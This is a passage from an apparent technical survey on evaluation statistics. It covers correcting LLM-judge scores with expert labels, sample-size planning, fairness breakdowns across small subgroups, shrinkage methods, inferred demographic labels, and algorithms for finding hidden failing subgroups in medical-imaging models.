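The same thing happens when the groups are systems. In Fiedler's biology test, the two judges' raw scores wrongly put Gemma about 12 points behind Qwen. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened the apparent gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points for the two judges, with confidence intervals that firmly excluded a tie. The formula had enlarged a mismatch in error rates by dividing it by a small J.

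Measuring error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting intervals were too wide to tell us much. With one judge, the interval for the difference between the models ran from −64 to +53 points. The tuned difference estimator, also calculated separately for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 13 to 15 points, when the true lead was 4.8. Fiedler advises reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between them, before trusting a corrected comparison.

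### What the judge saves in each language

Separate corrections are right on average in both languages, but they differ greatly in precision. This table gives the variance of each estimate as a percentage of the variance you would get from the same number of labels without the judge. The percentages apply when the judge has scored many more conversations than the experts have labelled.

| Method | Language A | Language B |
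|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 100% | 100% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 63% | about 1,200% |
| Difference estimator | 50% | 103% |
| Tuned difference estimator | 39% | 92% |

The tuned estimator cuts the variance by 61% in language A, where ρ² is 0.61, and by about 8% in language B, where ρ² is 0.08. The untuned version does worse than the labels alone whenever the best weight is below a half. The best weight is 0.70 in A and 0.45 in B, so the untuned version does slightly worse than the labels alone in B. The proxy therefore reduces variance least in B, where it is worst and the team most needs help.

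Rogan and Gladen's formula does so badly in B because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates. It doesn't use the share of conversations in the validation sample that the experts marked as failures, which is the most direct evidence of the failure rate. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, the formula's variance is always higher than the difference estimator's.

The judge's 81.6% agreement with experts in B doesn't show any of this. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that at any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%, some judges don't reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed.

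### Planning the number of human reviews

Kim wants evaluators to work out how many expert reviews they need before they start, as medical researchers do for a clinical trial. Kim's method applies a *doubly robust* estimator to a two-phase sample:

estimate = (1/N) × [Σ m_i + Σ (y_i − m_i) / π_i].

The first sum runs over all N cases, and m_i is the expert rating the team predicts from the judge's score. The second runs over the reviewed cases, where y_i is the expert's actual rating and π_i is the probability that the case was selected for review. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are right, which explains the name. Since the team set the probabilities itself, a poor prediction model can't bias the result. If m_i is the judge's verdict and every case has the same chance of review, the formula reduces to the difference estimator.

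The team can apply this correction in language B using the 149 labels from the two-phase sample. The judge flagged 64 of the 1,000 conversations. Experts reviewed 32 of those and found 12 false alarms. Each stands for 2, so the team subtracts 24. Experts also reviewed 117 of the conversations the judge passed and found 20 failures. Each stands for 8, so the team adds 160. The corrected total is 64 − 24 + 160 = 200 failures, which matches the true count.

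Suppose a team would need n₀ reviews without a judge. If every case has the same chance of review, solving Kim's variance equation for the number needed with one gives

n = n₀(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²n₀/N).

In Kim's example, a team needs n₀ = 200 reviews without a judge, but only 65 if a judge with ρ² = 0.7 scores 2,000 cases. Having the judge score more cases soon stops helping, because the team always needs at least n₀(1 − ρ²) reviews, which is 60 here.

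For the chatbot, estimating the failure rate in A to within 2 points takes about 456 labels without the judge and 182 with it. In B, estimating the failure rate to within 5 points takes 246 labels without the judge and about 231 with it.

The team can still use the judge to help language B, by spending there the labels it saves in A. An earlier plan divided 500 labels into 254 for A and 246 for B. With the tuned estimator, about 100 labels in A give the same precision as 254 did. Moving the other 154 to B narrows its margin from 5 points to 3.8. (A hundred labels in A would contain only about five failures, so the weight λ would be rather uncertain, and a cautious team would move fewer.)

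The value of ρ² in the formula usually comes from a pilot study. Kim warns that if the pilot overestimates ρ², perhaps because its cases don't resemble the full set, too few reviews will be planned. If the team calculated ρ² from both languages together, it would get 0.45 and plan only 153 labels for B, which would give a margin of about 6.1 points there instead of 5. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value of ρ².

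### A limit on the savings

Dorner and colleagues ask how many labels the best possible correction could save. They assume that scores are yes or no, the labelled cases are a random sample, and the estimate is unbiased and uses only the scores, without modelling which questions are hard. They also assume that the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system succeeds. Under these conditions ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed, however many cases it scores.

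Suppose a system fails on 10% of cases and the judge's verdict is also wrong on 10%. The saving is largest if all the judge's errors are false alarms. The judge then catches every failure, but it flags 20% of cases and half of its flags are wrong, so ρ² = 0.44 and the saving is 44%. If half the errors are false alarms and half are missed failures, the saving drops to 20%.

The last assumption is meant to describe evaluating a new model that is better than any available judge. It makes most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. If judging is much easier, the judge can be more accurate than the model and the limit doesn't apply. Dorner and colleagues also prove a looser limit for the tuned estimator. If the judge makes only a fraction ε of the mistakes that the model makes, a set of labels can be as useful as one up to 2/ε times as large.

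In both languages, the judge in the example is wrong less often than the chatbot fails, so the looser limit applies. In language A, the judge is wrong on 2.4% of conversations and the chatbot fails on 5%, so the labels could be worth up to 4.2 times as many. They are worth 2.6 times as many. In language B, the limit is about 2.2, but the labels are worth only 1.08 times as many. The theorem therefore shows when a large saving is impossible, but a team still has to measure how much it actually saves.

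Savings in practice have mostly been modest. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving for several models on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and on MT-Bench. It stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving somewhat, but not above a factor of two for the strongest systems. They also cite a 2018 study that applied essentially the same correction to BLEU and similar metrics and gained only about 10%. These experiments use judges from 2024 or earlier. A better judge will save more on an old system, but the theorem still applies whenever the new system is better than the judge.

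### Savings measured within groups

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) introduced a version of the tuned estimator that divides the cases into strata and corrects each stratum separately. Later work has tested which part of such a procedure improves the estimates.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted cases into ten bins by the judge's score, sampled each bin in proportion to its size and averaged the human labels. They tested this on three sets of human preferences and the answers of 19 question-answering systems. People had already labelled every case, so the researchers could compare each estimate from a quarter of the labels with the result from all of them. Without the bins, the mean squared error was 7–62% higher on the preference data, and almost three times as high for one of the question-answering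 systems.

Binning and correcting mostly use the same information, so a team gains little from doing both. Without bins, a correction fitted to the labels reduced the error by 5–38% on the preference data. After binning, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1.0–5.3%. For a judge that only flags or passes, binning and correcting are equivalent. Sampling flagged and passed conversations in proportion to their numbers would also cut the variance by about 8% in B and 61% in A.

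Liu and colleagues also tried labeling more answers from bins where the judge's scores indicated uncertainty. Across the 19 systems, the effect on error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the scores indicated near certainty that the answers in the top bin were supported by their sources, so that bin got 5 labels instead of 25, even though people had found 23% of its answers unsupported. More precise scores didn't always help the researchers pick the best system.

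*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) measured savings for each group separately. It estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of task using 932 labels, about 27 per type. The table gives the typical error in the estimated accuracy for a task type, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Proxy | Labels alone | Difference estimator | Tuned version |
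|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an earlier mathematics model answered correctly | 0.082 | 0.106 | 0.080 |
| Share of earlier models that answered correctly | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.074 |

With the weak proxy, the untuned correction hurt the estimates about as much as discarding 40% of the labels would have. Tuning prevented this loss but brought almost no improvement. With the strong proxy, both versions helped about as much as adding 23% more labels. Kawano and colleagues got larger gains by also using data from each task type to improve the estimates for the others.

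Emmenegger and colleagues tried to learn the relationship between judge and human ratings from other groups and then correct it with each group's own labels. They prove that with many labels this can improve on the tuned estimator only if the relationship is curved. A judge that only flags or passes has two possible scores, and a straight line fits any two points, so labels from language A couldn't improve the judge in B this way. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, with a stratified version for judges whose accuracy is uneven.

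### What breaks the guarantees

A correction is unbiased only if the validation sample represents the cases it corrects, the judge and the chatbot stay the same, and the labels are right. The next table shows the average result in language B when one of these conditions fails. Both methods use separate corrections for B, and the difference estimator is the untuned version.

| What goes wrong | True failure rate | Rogan-Gladen | Difference estimator |
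|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Failures are twice as likely as sound conversations to get a label | 20% | 20% | 31% |
| Flagged conversations are four times as likely to get a label, and the team forgets the weights | 20% | −12% | 12% |
| The chatbot improves and the team reuses the old correction | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| The judge's false alarm rate rises from 3% to 5% and the team reuses the old correction | 20% | 29% | 22% |
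| Experts miss a tenth of the failures | 20% | 18% | 18% |

Failures might be more likely to get a label because users complain about them. Kawano and colleagues simulated a similar bias using real conversations with user ratings, making responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to enter the sample. As the sample grew, the estimates stayed wrong by about the same amount, while the confidence intervals shrank and missed the true value more often. PPI doesn't solve this, because the judge's errors in such a sample differ from its errors overall. If the team knows the selection probabilities, as it does when it chooses to oversample flagged conversations, it can correct the estimate with weights, but it usually doesn't know how likely its users are to complain.

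Rogan and Gladen's formula still works under two of these faults because it depends only on the judge's error rates, which neither fault changes. Lee and colleagues showed, as Fiedler recounts, that the formula can still work when the cases change if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. But the new chatbot's mistakes may be harder for a judge to spot, as Gemma's were for Fiedler's judges. When the judge's error rates do change, the formula divides the resulting change in the flagged rate by J. In B, a 1.6-point rise in the flagged rate raises the formula's estimate by 9.4 points and the difference estimator's by only 1.6.

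Neither method can correct errors in the experts' labels, because both treat those labels as the truth. More labels would only bring the estimate closer to 18%, the rate these experts would report if they read every conversation in language B.

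## Breaking results down by group

The chatbot's developers can correct the judge separately for each language only because they know the language of each conversation and chose to compare results by language. They could have divided the conversations by the user's age, dialect or phone instead. A disaggregated evaluation involves many such choices, and the same system can look fair or unfair depending on them.

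### Designing the comparison

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) sets out these decisions, using face recognition as its main example. Evaluators have to decide whether to explore, by looking for differences worth investigating, or to confirm a hypothesis they stated in advance. To confirm one, they must account for everything else that could affect performance. This is so difficult that Barocas and colleagues regard most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory.

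Evaluators then choose the groups, using either social categories, such as race and gender, or observable features, such as skin tone and hairstyle. Social categories have a much greater effect on people's lives, but they are harder to assign and people dispute them. Combinations of characteristics also matter. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made more errors on women with darker skin than on women overall or people with darker skin overall. Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting results for single characteristics and for combinations.

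Existing datasets often contain too few people from the groups of interest. Women with darker skin made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the two face datasets that Buolamwini and Gebru considered using. They built their own from official photographs of members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. Such photographs have similar lighting and poses, so those factors are unlikely to explain a difference between groups. But official portraits wouldn't show that poor light reduces the accuracy of face detection more for people with darker skin. Data from real use would show this but may include few people from small groups. Recruiting people specifically for the test gives evaluators the most control but is the most expensive option.

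A real difference between groups can have a different cause from the one it suggests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that face-recognition systems more often failed to match two photographs of the same person when that person was Asian. It noted that this might be because the time between the two photographs differed between groups. Researchers at Stanford ruled out wording as the cause of a difference in speech recognition by comparing Black and white people saying the same words. The systems made more errors for Black speakers.

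The choice of metric determines which failures an evaluation can find. If a face-recognition system controls a workplace door, a false match lets in a stranger and harms the employer, while a missed match locks out an employee. An evaluator who reports only one kind of error can't find a disparity in the other. Presentation also affects how large a disparity seems. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a system that misses 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people. Non-binary people are ten times as likely to be missed, but the gap may sound small if the evaluator reports it as 9 percentage points.

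Finally, evaluators choose how much to publish. ProPublica, a news organisation, released its data and code when it reported racial disparities in a tool that predicts reoffending, and many researchers have since reanalysed the data. Companies often publish nothing about their own tests. Publishing a test set also has risks, because someone could use it to train a harmful system. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore limited their photographs to non-commercial research, so a company that wanted to check its own product had to build a similar set.

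### What practitioners find difficult

For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) interviewed people from ten product teams at three technology companies, then helped seven of the teams plan a disaggregated evaluation. Thirty-three people took part in all.

Some teams could choose quickly because they had a standard metric, such as the share of words a speech recogniser gets wrong, but most had none. One team measured its text predictions by how often users accepted them, although a manager pointed out that usage didn't show whether the product was achieving what the team wanted. Fraud specialists wanted another team's fraud-detection model to be strict, while business staff wanted it to flag fewer clients. The team let its customers, the money-transfer companies, choose the metric, and nobody consulted the people whose payments the system might block.

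Every team listed more groups than it could study. Team members suggested giving priority to groups that would suffer the most serious harm, but few teams had any contact with those groups, so they had to guess. They also considered how easily they could get data or fix a problem, how bad the publicity would be, and which customers mattered most to the business. These criteria tend to favour people whom technology already serves well. One team noted that it could easily fix problems for speakers of British English, who are unlikely to be the worst served.

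Privacy rules often kept teams from collecting data on race, age or gender. Several considered asking colleagues to volunteer the information, but the way a technology company's employees write and talk isn't representative of all its users. Deadlines were also an obstacle. None of the teams continued planning between the two workshops, which were two to six weeks apart, although Madaio and colleagues had encouraged them to.

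The researchers recruited partly through message boards about fairness in AI, so these teams were probably more interested in the subject than most. The difficulties seem to persist. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on 26 interviews with practitioners across 23 countries, calls for teams and the people affected to agree on what fairness means and how to measure it.

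### Small groups and chance differences

Combining characteristics quickly produces small groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a test set of 5,000 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. The set contained 2,689 women, of whom 620 were aged 80 or over, and six of those were Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of sex, age band and race or ethnicity, eight had fewer than 10 cases and nearly half had fewer than 25.

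If a system is right 80% of the time, an estimate of its accuracy from six cases has a margin of error of about 32 percentage points. Evaluators often respond by dropping groups this small or merging them into "other", which can hide a failure as effectively as an overall average does.

Reporting every group separately creates a different problem, because chance alone will make some groups look bad. Suppose a system is right exactly 80% of the time for everyone, and evaluators divide 5,000 test cases equally between groups:

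| Number of groups | Cases in each | Expected gap between best and worst group | Chance that at least one group differs significantly from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.9 points | 10% |
| 10 | 500 | 5.5 points | 40% |
| 40 | 125 | 15 points | 87% |
| 100 | 50 | 28 points | 99% |

The true gap between groups is zero in every row. With 50 cases per group, each group's estimate has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. The highest and lowest of 100 such estimates differ by about five standard errors on average, or 28 points. The last column uses the usual 5% significance level, which would produce about five false positives among the 100 groups.

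*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six ways of summarising differences between groups, including the gap between best and worst. All six overstated the true differences on average. A company could therefore conclude that its model treats people less equally by language than by age merely because it compared more languages than age bands. It might then make the model worse for everybody to fix a disparity that doesn't exist.

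One of the six summaries, the variance between groups, is easy to correct:

expected variance of the observed results = true variance between groups + average squared standard error.

Evaluators can estimate the last term and subtract it. With 100 equally served groups of 50, the observed variance would be about 0.0032, all of it noise, and the corrected variance would be about zero.

Evaluators often calculate confidence intervals by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing many new samples from the data they already have. This adds the noise a second time. When Lum and colleagues simulated 1,000 evaluations with no true differences, the ordinary 95% intervals never included zero, even when the researchers subtracted the noise once. Subtracting it twice brought the share containing the true value to over 99%.

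They also tried both methods on a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model's sensitivity appeared to differ by race and age under the ordinary intervals, but the corrected intervals were consistent with equal sensitivity across groups. Only about 15 people in the test records, or 0.1%, were over 85.

Evaluators can also avoid false alarms by demanding stronger evidence from each group, for example by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of groups. But this makes real failures easier to miss. With 100 groups of 50, it would cut the chance of detecting a group with a true accuracy of 65% from about 70% to about 25%. A better plan is to choose a few important comparisons in advance and treat the rest as leads. Evaluators can then collect new cases from the group that looks worst. The new result won't be exaggerated in the same way,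 because they didn't use those cases to choose the group.

Even a very large dataset may support few firm conclusions about subgroups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) used records of more than 250,000 critical-care admissions to look for patients on whom two prediction models disagreed. Once the analysis allowed for the number of groups examined, only the broad group of patients with heart conditions had enough cases for a clear result. The estimate for a narrower group, defined by age as well, was high but too uncertain to act on.

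Counting related cases as separate ones also makes evidence look stronger than it is. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed a speech-recognition test with 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. Treating every recording as independent, they found evidence that race and gender had a combined effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. When they averaged the results for each speaker, that evidence disappeared, although race and gender each still had an effect.

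If the groups are small, finding no difference between them is also weak evidence that none exists. In the diabetes data, Herlihy and colleagues detected no variation between groups in how often the model missed patients who were later readmitted, but they concluded that the samples were too small to tell whether there was any.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

Six Hispanic women aged 80 or over reveal little by themselves, but the data also include hundreds of other women of that age, and other Hispanic patients. Statisticians have methods for *borrowing strength*, which means using results from other groups to improve the estimate for a small one. The simplest is *shrinkage*, which pulls each group's estimate towards the average. Kawano and colleagues use a version from 1979, the Fay–Herriot model:

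smoothed estimate = γ × group's own estimate + (1 − γ) × predicted value,

γ = σ² / (σ² + d).

Here d is the variance of the group's own estimate, and σ² is how much the true values vary around the prediction. In the simplest case, the predicted value is the average of all groups. A group with many cases has a small d, so γ is close to 1 and its estimate barely moves, while the estimate for a group with few cases moves most of the way to the prediction.

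Kawano and colleagues first use a proxy to correct each group's estimate, as a team would use the judge's scores, and then smooth the corrected estimates. They can also pull a group's estimate towards those of other groups in the same category, such as types of task from the same benchmark. Smoothing improved the estimates for a set of real conversations as well as for phi-4's benchmark results.

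Herlihy and colleagues use *structured regression*, which builds up each group's result from effects for age, sex and race, plus a separate effect for each combination. The method penalises large effects. With no penalty, it returns each group's raw result, and with a very large penalty, it gives every group the same result. They choose a penalty between these extremes by testing how well each setting predicts held-out data.

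They tested this on repeated samples of 5,000 admissions, comparing the estimates with results from all 73,988. Structured regression and two older kinds of shrinkage performed about equally well, and all three were much more accurate than the raw results, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression also gave confidence intervals that were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

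*SureMap*, a related method by Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), can also use results from other organisations. Many companies buy the same AI model and test it on their own customers, and they may be willing to share group averages even if they can't share customer records. SureMap starts from these averages and estimates from the data how much to rely on them.

Khodak and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts income, trained on Californians and evaluated separately in 50 other states and territories. In a typical state, the method halved the average error compared with using only each group's own data, and it improved the estimates in all but two of the states and territories. On 20 sets of speech recordings, it reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Adding results from even one other organisation helped.

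These gains are averages across groups, so they can hide a group whose estimate gets worse with smoothing. Suppose the chatbot works in 30 languages, its failure rates across them average 6% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and experts label 20 conversations in each language. For a language with a true failure rate of 5%, smoothing reduces the typical error from about 5 points to 1.5. But in language B, where the chatbot fails in 20% of conversations, γ is only about 0.1. Even if 4 of the 20 labeled conversations are failures, matching the true rate, the smoothed estimate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 6%, or about 7%. With 246 labels from B and the same observed rate, the estimate would still be only about 14%.

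The raw estimate of 20% is very imprecise, but it might lead a team to label more conversations in B, which the smoothed 7% alone probably wouldn't. Khodak and colleagues warn that their method makes groups look more alike than they are, which could make people overconfident about fairness, and they urge people to look at confidence intervals too. In the speech-recognition test, structured regression also moved the results for Black men, who had the most errors, and white women, who had the fewest, towards the middle.

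Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing the raw results beside the smoothed ones. They can also pull each group's estimate towards those of similar groups instead of the overall average. If the chatbot does badly in most languages with little training data, the results from those languages would raise the estimate for B.

### When nobody recorded the group

All of these methods require evaluators to know who belongs to which group, but the law sometimes limits what they can collect. American lenders generally may not ask credit applicants about race, with exceptions such as mortgages. European data protection law allows organisations to process information about ethnic origin or health only under specific exceptions. Barocas and colleagues also point to an Illinois law that has led to many lawsuits over how companies collect and use biometric data. There are also practical barriers.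 Because of existing agreements with customers, some of the teams that Madaio and colleagues studied would have had to make major changes to their engineering infrastructure or data-sharing policies. Many also had little experience of collecting demographic data.

Researchers therefore sometimes infer the group. A common American method, Bayesian improved surname geocoding, estimates a person's race from their surname and address:

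P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

Suppose half of the people with a certain surname are Black, and a Black person is three times as likely as anyone else to live in a certain neighbourhood. The surname alone gives even odds that someone is Black. Adding the address raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. This method assumes that within each race, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

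An inferred label is itself a proxy, and its errors can bias the measured gap. Let p be the share of people labelled as members of a group who really are members, and q the share of people labelled as non-members who really are not. If mistakes in the labels have nothing to do with the system's failures within each true group, then

measured gap = (p + q − 1) × true gap.

Suppose a system fails for 20% of a group's members and 5% of everyone else. If the evaluation measure detects 70% of failures and correctly passes 95% of successes in both groups, the measured failure rates are 18% and 8.25%. The measured gap is about 10 points instead of the true 15.

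If mistakes in inferring race are related to the system's failures, the gap can look too large instead. For example, a system might fail for 30% of Black patients in segregated neighbourhoods and 10% of those elsewhere. If half of Black patients live in each type of area, their true failure rate is 20%. But if the inference recognises only those in segregated neighbourhoods as Black, the measured rate will be 30%.

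Because of this uncertainty, Elzayn and colleagues reported a range for the racial gap in tax audits. They calculated one estimate by weighting taxpayers by their inferred probability of being Black, and another by regression. The true gap lies between the two estimates if Black taxpayers are audited more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same inferred probability, and if taxpayers with higher inferred probabilities are audited more often than taxpayers of the same race with lower ones.

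Evaluators can check inferred labels by asking a random sample of people which group they belong to and comparing their answers with the labels, separately for cases where the system failed and cases where it didn't. This also gives people some say in how an organisation classifies them. Barocas and colleagues point out that inferring someone's race or gender imposes a label on them, and that some people may not want such an evaluation.

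### What a gap means

A system can do better for one group than another even when evaluators have reliable labels, large groups and accurate outcomes. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that this gap doesn't necessarily indicate a flaw in the model, and that equal results don't show the model is fair. They ask how an ideal model, which gives everyone the correct risk based on the available information, would perform in situations where the right goal is to predict as accurately as possible for every group.

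In an invented example, a model assesses 1,000 younger and 1,000 older patients. Some have a 60% risk of a disease and the rest have a 10% risk. The model identifies each patient's risk correctly and flags everyone whose risk is 60%.

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| At 60% risk, all flagged | 200 | 600 |
| At 10% risk, none flagged | 800 | 400 |
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 400 |
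| Patients with the disease who are flagged | 120 | 360 |
| **Sensitivity** | **60%** | **90%** |
| **False alarm rate** | **10%** | **40%** |

The model treats patients with the same risk in the same way, but its sensitivity and false alarm rate are both 30 percentage points higher for older patients than for younger ones. Both gaps arise because more of the older patients are at high risk, so training the model on more patients wouldn't remove the gaps.

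Equal results can be just as misleading. Suppose the model wrongly treats everyone over 80 as low-risk, and people over 80 make up a third of the older patients at high risk. It now flags only 240 of the 400 older patients with the disease. Its sensitivity is 60% in both age groups, so a breakdown by age would make the faulty model look fairer than the sound one.

To interpret a gap, evaluators have to make assumptions about why the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues express these as causal graphs, which are diagrams showing what influences what. The main cases are:

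| What differs between groups | What can explain a gap in an ideal model's performance |
|---|---|
| How common the risk factors are, although the same factors mean the same risk | The patients' risk factors |
| How common the disease is, although it causes the same symptoms | Whether patients have the disease, if the model doesn't use group membership |
| What the same risk factors or symptoms mean for a patient's risk | Neither of these alone; only the risk scores, if they are ideal for each group |

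In none of these cases does an ideal model have to perform equally well for every group.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a *controlled evaluation* to test such explanations. Evaluators weight the whole population to match the group's mix of risk factors, then compare the model's result for the weighted population with its result for the group. In the example, the sound model has a sensitivity of 90% for both older patients and the weighted population, so the mix explains the gap. The faulty model has a sensitivity of 67.5% for the weighted population and 60% for older patients, which suggests that it handles older patients badly.

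Researchers used census data to test models that predicted people's income or whether they had public health insurance. For income, differences in people's recorded characteristics explained much of the variation in model performance across racial and ethnic groups. These differences generally didn't explain the variation for insurance, and giving that model people's race or ethnicity improved its predictions for nearly every group.

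A controlled evaluation can also miss a bad model. If a model makes errors on a symptom at any age, but the symptom occurs mainly in older patients, weighting by symptoms makes the gap between age groups disappear. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The method also treats the recorded outcome as correct, so it can't detect a faulty proxy such as health spending.

Breaking results down by group can also mislead evaluators when the data are unrepresentative. Suppose ill patients from one group are less likely to reach a hospital, so its records leave many of them out. Even a model that is ideal on those records will give wrong risk estimates for that group in the wider population, and evaluators can't detect the error from the records alone. An ideal model's predictions remain correct for people outside the data if inclusion depends only on characteristics the model takes into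 account. Evaluators can rely on an ordinary or controlled breakdown only if they can justify an assumption about who is missing.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend controlled evaluations in addition to ordinary breakdowns, but there are good reasons to report the ordinary breakdown first. The sound model in the example misses 40% of younger patients with the disease, and those patients go untreated whatever the reason for the gap. Herlihy and colleagues make the same point about speech recognition. If a system makes more errors for one group because of poor recordings, the errors do just as much harm, but knowing the cause may suggest a better remedy, such as noise-removal software.

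Controlling for the wrong thing can also hide a problem. If one group mostly uses hospitals with poor scanners, comparing patients within the same hospital could make the gap disappear even though the group still gets worse diagnoses. A company that wants its product to look fair has a reason to control for factors that shrink the gap.

Simple breakdowns have also proved useful. Buolamwini and Gebru showed without a causal graph that gender classifiers failed on women with darker skin. According to follow-up work cited by Barocas and colleagues, the companies responsible then addressed the disparities. Evaluators should therefore publish each group's raw results, with the number of cases and the margin of error, and add any controlled comparison with its assumptions stated. A hospital that sees the 60% figure for younger patients can order a further test for them even if its experts disagree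 about what causes the gap.

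## Finding failing groups that nobody named

Evaluators can break results down by a category such as language or age only if they have thought of it. A model may also fail on a group that nobody has listed and that no column in the data identifies. Researchers look for such groups by examining errors by hand, clustering similar cases, or searching through combinations of recorded features.

### Hidden groups in medical images

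Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) coined the term "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan. A model that learns only the broad label can do well on the common kinds and badly on a rare one, and a test that uses the same label won't show the failure. The researchers tried three ways of finding such groups and found performance differences of up to 20% on medically important groups.

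In *schema completion*, an expert adds finer labels to the test cases. A radiologist did this for a model that detects hip fractures. The model found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 across the neck of the thigh bone. Those 81 made up an eighth of all the fractures but accounted for more than half of the dozen or so that the model missed. The method is thorough but slow, and it covers only the categories that the expert thinks of.

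In *error auditing*, an expert looks through a model's mistakes for patterns. A radiologist who reviewed a model for detecting collapsed lungs noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model's performance was measured by AUC, the chance that it gives a random ill patient a higher score than a random healthy one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Its AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall AUC was still 0.87 because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain. The model had evidently learned to recognise the treatment, and it did worse on untreated patients, whose lives are most at risk.

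The last method uses an algorithm to sort the cases into clusters and compares their error rates. On the chest X-rays, only 17% of cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error one, so a doctor would have had a good clue that the model did worse on cases without a drain. On bone and joint X-rays, the same method found nothing useful, although the model was much worse at recognising degenerative joint disease (AUC 0.76) than abnormalities in general (0.91). The labels probably contributed to the model's lower performance, since only 60% of the degenerative cases were labelled abnormal.

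### How a discovery algorithm works

Later algorithms look for clusters of examples that share both a theme and a type of mistake. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known three-step algorithm of this kind.

1. **Embed.** A separate model turns each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases get similar numbers. Domino uses models such as CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions and can place a picture and a phrase in the same numerical space.
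2. **Cluster.** Domino groups the cases by their content, their true label and the evaluated model's prediction. One cluster might contain X-rays that look alike, show a collapsed lung and got the prediction "healthy".
3. **Describe.** Domino averages the numbers for each cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches what remains. The subtraction keeps it from describing a cluster of bird photographs as "bird".

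The clustering step chooses the groups that maximise

Σ_i log Σ_j P(j) × P(z_i | j) × P(y_i | j)^γ × P(ŷ_i | j)^γ,

where j is a group and z_i, y_i and ŷ_i are the content, true label and prediction for case i. The setting γ controls a trade-off. If γ is small, the clusters contain similar-looking cases that may have nothing to do with errors. If it is very large, they contain the same kind of error but may have no common theme.

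Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 tasks with photographs, medical images and brain recordings, each containing a known group on which the model did badly. Domino found 36% of these groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked phrase named the right group in 35–41% of tests, depending on the cause of the failure. But when a model for photographs relied on a misleading clue, as the lung model relied on drains, simply sorting the cases by true label and prediction worked better than Domino.

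A search that misses almost two-thirds of known groups can't show that a model has no failing groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give developers a false sense of security. The embedding model may also place two kinds of patient close together, in which case the clustering won't separate them. *CB-SLICE* (2026) raises a similar concern about earlier methods. It clusters errors by named concepts inside the evaluated model, which also makes the groups easier to explain.

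### Discovered groups compared with age and sex

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) examined whether discovering groups reveals more than an ordinary breakdown. They used a version of Domino to sort medical images into 15 groups, then compared accuracy across these groups with a breakdown by recorded features, including age and sex.

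A model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays was around 90% accurate on most of the discovered groups, but less than 60% accurate on some. The breakdown by 20 recorded features showed no group with accuracy that low. The discovered groups also mixed ages, sexes and ethnicities, so no demographic breakdown would have found them. For a model that looks for skin cancer, the algorithm found a group of 738 images on which the model was only 5% accurate.

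The comparison somewhat favours discovery, because Bissoto and colleagues gave each image the average accuracy of all the recorded groups it belonged to, which narrows the range of accuracies. They averaged the discovered groups' results only over repeated runs of the same method.

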